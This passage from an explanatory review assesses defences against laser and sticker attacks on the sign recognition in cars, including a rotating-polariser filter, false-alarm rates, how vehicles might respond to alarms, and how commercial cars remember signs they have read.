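An optical filter can do some of this work without software. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Laser Shield*, placed a rotating polariser in front of a camera. A polariser passes light waves that oscillate along one direction, called its axis. Daylight oscillates in all directions, whereas the light from the team's lasers oscillated in one. If θ is the angle between that direction and the polariser's axis, the intensity of the laser light after the polariser is

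I_out = I_in cos² θ

An ideal polariser at 90 degrees to the laser's polarisation blocks the laser completely. It passes half of unpolarised light at any angle, so the sign stays visible, although this would leave a camera with less light at night.

The correct polariser angle depends on the laser, so the system has to search for it. It turns the polariser through 90 degrees in steps, takes an image at each step and adds up the squares of all the red, green and blue values. It then returns to the angle with the lowest total. Using the three colours separately keeps the total sensitive to blue lasers.

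The paper argues that a quarter turn covers the full range of intensities, but this holds only for some starting angles. A search from θ = −45° to 45°, for example, finds no angle that blocks more than half of the laser light. A half turn would always include the darkest position.

Zhang and colleagues used 200-milliwatt lasers in a dark optical laboratory to photograph 27 scenes, combining three traffic signs, three laser colours and three beam directions. With the polariser at the best angle, the victim model was correct in every scene, including all those in which the laser had fooled it. The team writes that about half of the attacks had succeeded, but the percentages for the other defences fit nine successful attacks out of 27 better. If nine succeeded, a 100% recovery rate is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%, at the one-sided 95% confidence level.

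The table compares the polariser with three software defences. Bit-depth reduction uses fewer brightness levels, and pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones.

| Defence | Successful attacks reversed | Correct labels kept when the attack had failed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 33.3% | 88.9% | 0.66 ms |
| Pixel deflection | 44.4% | 88.9% | 8.1 ms |
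| Diffusion model | 88.9% | 83.4% | 3.5 s |
| Laser Shield | 100% | 100% | 0.35 ms |

The diffusion model came closest, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 49 metres while the model ran. Running times also transfer poorly between studies. Bit-depth reduction took 0.66 milliseconds in the table, while Chen and colleagues reported an average of about 20 milliseconds for a group of filters that includes it.

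Laser Shield's 0.35 milliseconds covers only the calculation for an image, and the team did not report how long the polariser takes to turn. Its laboratory images used ten angles, and recording ten frames takes a third of a second even if the polariser turns instantly. Because the car is moving, the picture changes during that time for reasons unrelated to the laser, so the lowest total may no longer indicate the best angle. A fixed polariser would avoid the search. Averaged over the ten angles, the polariser reversed 60% of the successful attacks.

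The team also tried the method outdoors on a stop sign, a bicycle-lane sign and a parked car, and it worked on all three. The team has not installed the system on a vehicle. An attacker could probably defeat the method with two lasers polarised at right angles to each other, since the polariser would brighten one as it dimmed the other. The infrared lamp and LEDs that Zimmer's and Kühr's teams tested normally emit unpolarised light, so the polariser would not single it out.

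### Ordinary causes of alarms

Low sun, emergency lights and headlights reflected by a sign can produce large, bright or strongly coloured areas. Rust, peeling film, graffiti, snow and harmless stickers add edges and segments to a sign, which affects tests for texture or unusual fragments. A worn sign may trigger an alarm every time a car passes it.

Feldman and colleagues provide the best measurements of a benign light source. They studied how emergency lights affect victim models but did not test an attack detector. Their study followed 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a primary cause of these crashes, and the team had no access to Tesla's detection software.

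The team fitted emergency lights to ordinary cars and ran four object-detection models on recordings from the seven driver-assistance systems. In one recording from the Tesla's camera, one model's confidence in detecting the car fell from 0.98 with the lights off to 0.03 in a frame with them on. The flashes changed the distribution of colours on the car. Three tracking programs failed to compensate for the lost detections. The effect was greatest in the dark, with one model's confidence falling to 0.59 in complete darkness but staying at 0.95 or above in bright sunlight.

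Light that changes the colours this much could well push a region statistic past its threshold. Voting over frames would not reliably remove the alarm. The blue lights flashed about 1.3 times a second, so one cycle lasts about 23 frames at 30 frames a second. If the light is bright for half of each cycle, it can disturb eleven or twelve frames in a row, enough for a majority in a ten-frame vote. The lights also make the victim model's output fluctuate, which would trigger a check for labels that flicker from frame to frame.

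Removing the flare first can reduce such alarms. Four earlier flare-removal methods took between 12 and 167 milliseconds per image on powerful graphics cards, and only the fastest took less than 40. Feldman and colleagues built one that takes 4 to 5 milliseconds. Their system sends the original image to the victim model and the cleaned image to a retrained copy, then combines the results, so a cleaning mistake cannot remove an object that the vehicle would otherwise have detected. The published times cover the cleaning step and one model, but the second model needs its own processor or additional time. A detector for planted perturbations could use the same arrangement, but cleaning might also remove a real laser spot before the detector could measure it.

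### Alarms per hour

Zimmer and colleagues' detector flagged 3.4% of benign images during driving. If a car passes 100 signs an hour and the detector makes one decision per sign with the same error rate, it raises 3.4 false alarms an hour, or about one every 18 minutes. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get more than 1,200 a year.

The number could be much higher if the detector can raise an alarm on any frame. A car at 50 km/h sees a sign for about two seconds as it approaches from 30 metres, which gives 60 frames. If false alarms were independent, 87% of signs would cause at least one:

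1 − (1 − 0.034)⁶⁰ ≈ 87%

At the other extreme, a sign triggers an alarm on all of its frames or on none, and the rate per sign is still 3.4%. The same measured rate could therefore mean anywhere from 3 to 87 alarms an hour. Finding out which figure is closer requires a test that counts alarms per sign or per hour of driving.

Kühr and colleagues' infrared detector flagged 0.007% of benign images. If it made one decision per sign, it would raise one false alarm in about 140 hours. A driver might tolerate this, though the rate comes from a small number of signs and the detector detects only one kind of attack.

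False alarms would be unevenly distributed if their causes were persistent, such as a sticker on a sign. A commuter who passes that sign twice a day might get an alarm there every time and almost none elsewhere. The vehicle could store the sign's location and ignore later alarms there, but an attacker could then tamper with a sign whose alarms were already being ignored.

### What the vehicle does with an alarm

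The harm from an error depends on what the vehicle does next. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, who reviewed 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, stress that an error in one component does not always cause harm, because it must persist through sensor fusion, tracking and route planning to change how the vehicle moves. By their rules, for example, an error leads to a collision or sudden braking only if it concerns something close to the vehicle. These rules are expert judgements rather than measurements. The same reasoning applies to false alarms, so an alarm about a distant sign does little harm if the vehicle can wait for a better view.

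The table compares possible responses.

| Response | After a false alarm | After a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | Risk of a collision from behind | The same risk, with little benefit unless the car needs to stop |
| Ignore the sign | The car misses a genuine sign | The car avoids the false label but may miss the genuine sign |
| Use the sign stored in a map | Little harm if the map is up to date | Correct sign if the map is up to date |
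| Ask the driver | Distraction, and less attention to later warnings | Correct sign if the driver is watching |

Braking hard at every alarm would be unacceptable with 3.4 false alarms an hour. Using map data instead would do less harm, but it fails for temporary signs. If roadworks have reduced the limit from 80 to 50 and dirt on the temporary sign triggers an alarm, the car would go back to 80. It could avoid this by choosing the lower of the two limits until it reads another sign.

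An attacker can also exploit a predictable response to alarms. If the vehicle ignores every flagged stop sign, any lamp or sticker that triggers the detector can make it miss the sign, however conspicuous the object is and even if it does not fool the victim model. The same lamp could stop traffic if vehicles brake on every alarm. A more accurate detector does not solve this, because the attacker only has to produce something that looks like an attack.

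### Sign memory in commercial cars

Commercial systems do not act on each frame separately. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested how long four recent car models retain a detected sign. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still retained the sign after 60 seconds. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps a detection for no more than three seconds.

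This memory makes a sign harder to hide, because the car can remember the sign after reading it successfully once during the approach. The researchers tested three published hiding attacks in 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. Only two combinations worked, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, a success rate of 6.67%. The attacks' original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacker had not seen. Each test had three runs at about 8 km/h. The researchers could not confirm that memory caused the low success rate, because the cars' software is closed.

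False alarms do less harm if the car remembers what it read in earlier frames. If a detector wrongly rejects 20 of the 60 frames of a clean sign, the car still has plenty of chances to read it in the other 40. The car misses the sign only if the false alarm lasts for nearly the whole approach.

Memory helps attacks that create a false sign or a wrong label, so the detector has to catch almost every misleading frame. Suppose it flags each frame independently with a probability of 74.7%, the rate Zimmer and colleagues measured while driving, and a single unflagged reading is enough to enter the memory. Over ten frames, the chance that at least one goes unflagged is 1 − 0.747¹⁰, or about 95%. The shortest display in the memory test lasted one second, so real systems may require several readings. A designer could enforce this by storing a sign only after several unflagged frames agree.

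The car must also wait for the detector's result before it stores a sign. This delay matters less than the comparison with the frame interval suggests, because all three models that read speed limits displayed the new limit only as the car passed the sign. A car that reads the sign from 30 metres away at 50 km/h has about two seconds before it passes, which is enough for every method in the table of running times except the slowest diffusion repairs.

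A car has less time to respond to a stop sign. Braking from 50 km/h at a gentle 3 metres per second squared takes 32 metres. If the car first reads the sign at 50 metres, it has 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to decide. Laser Guard's 57 milliseconds would use less than a twentieth of this time, and Jedi's 1.1 seconds would use most of it. If glare or a small image delays the first reading until 30 metres, the car already has to brake harder, and each tenth of a second spent deciding shortens the remaining braking distance by 1.4 metres.

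None of these studies identifies a production vehicle that runs a detector for planted perturbations. Sign memory or differences between victim models could also explain why 28 of the 30 hiding attacks failed, so the failures are not evidence of a detector. When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings to Tesla, the company replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme. It did not say whether its cars check for such changes.
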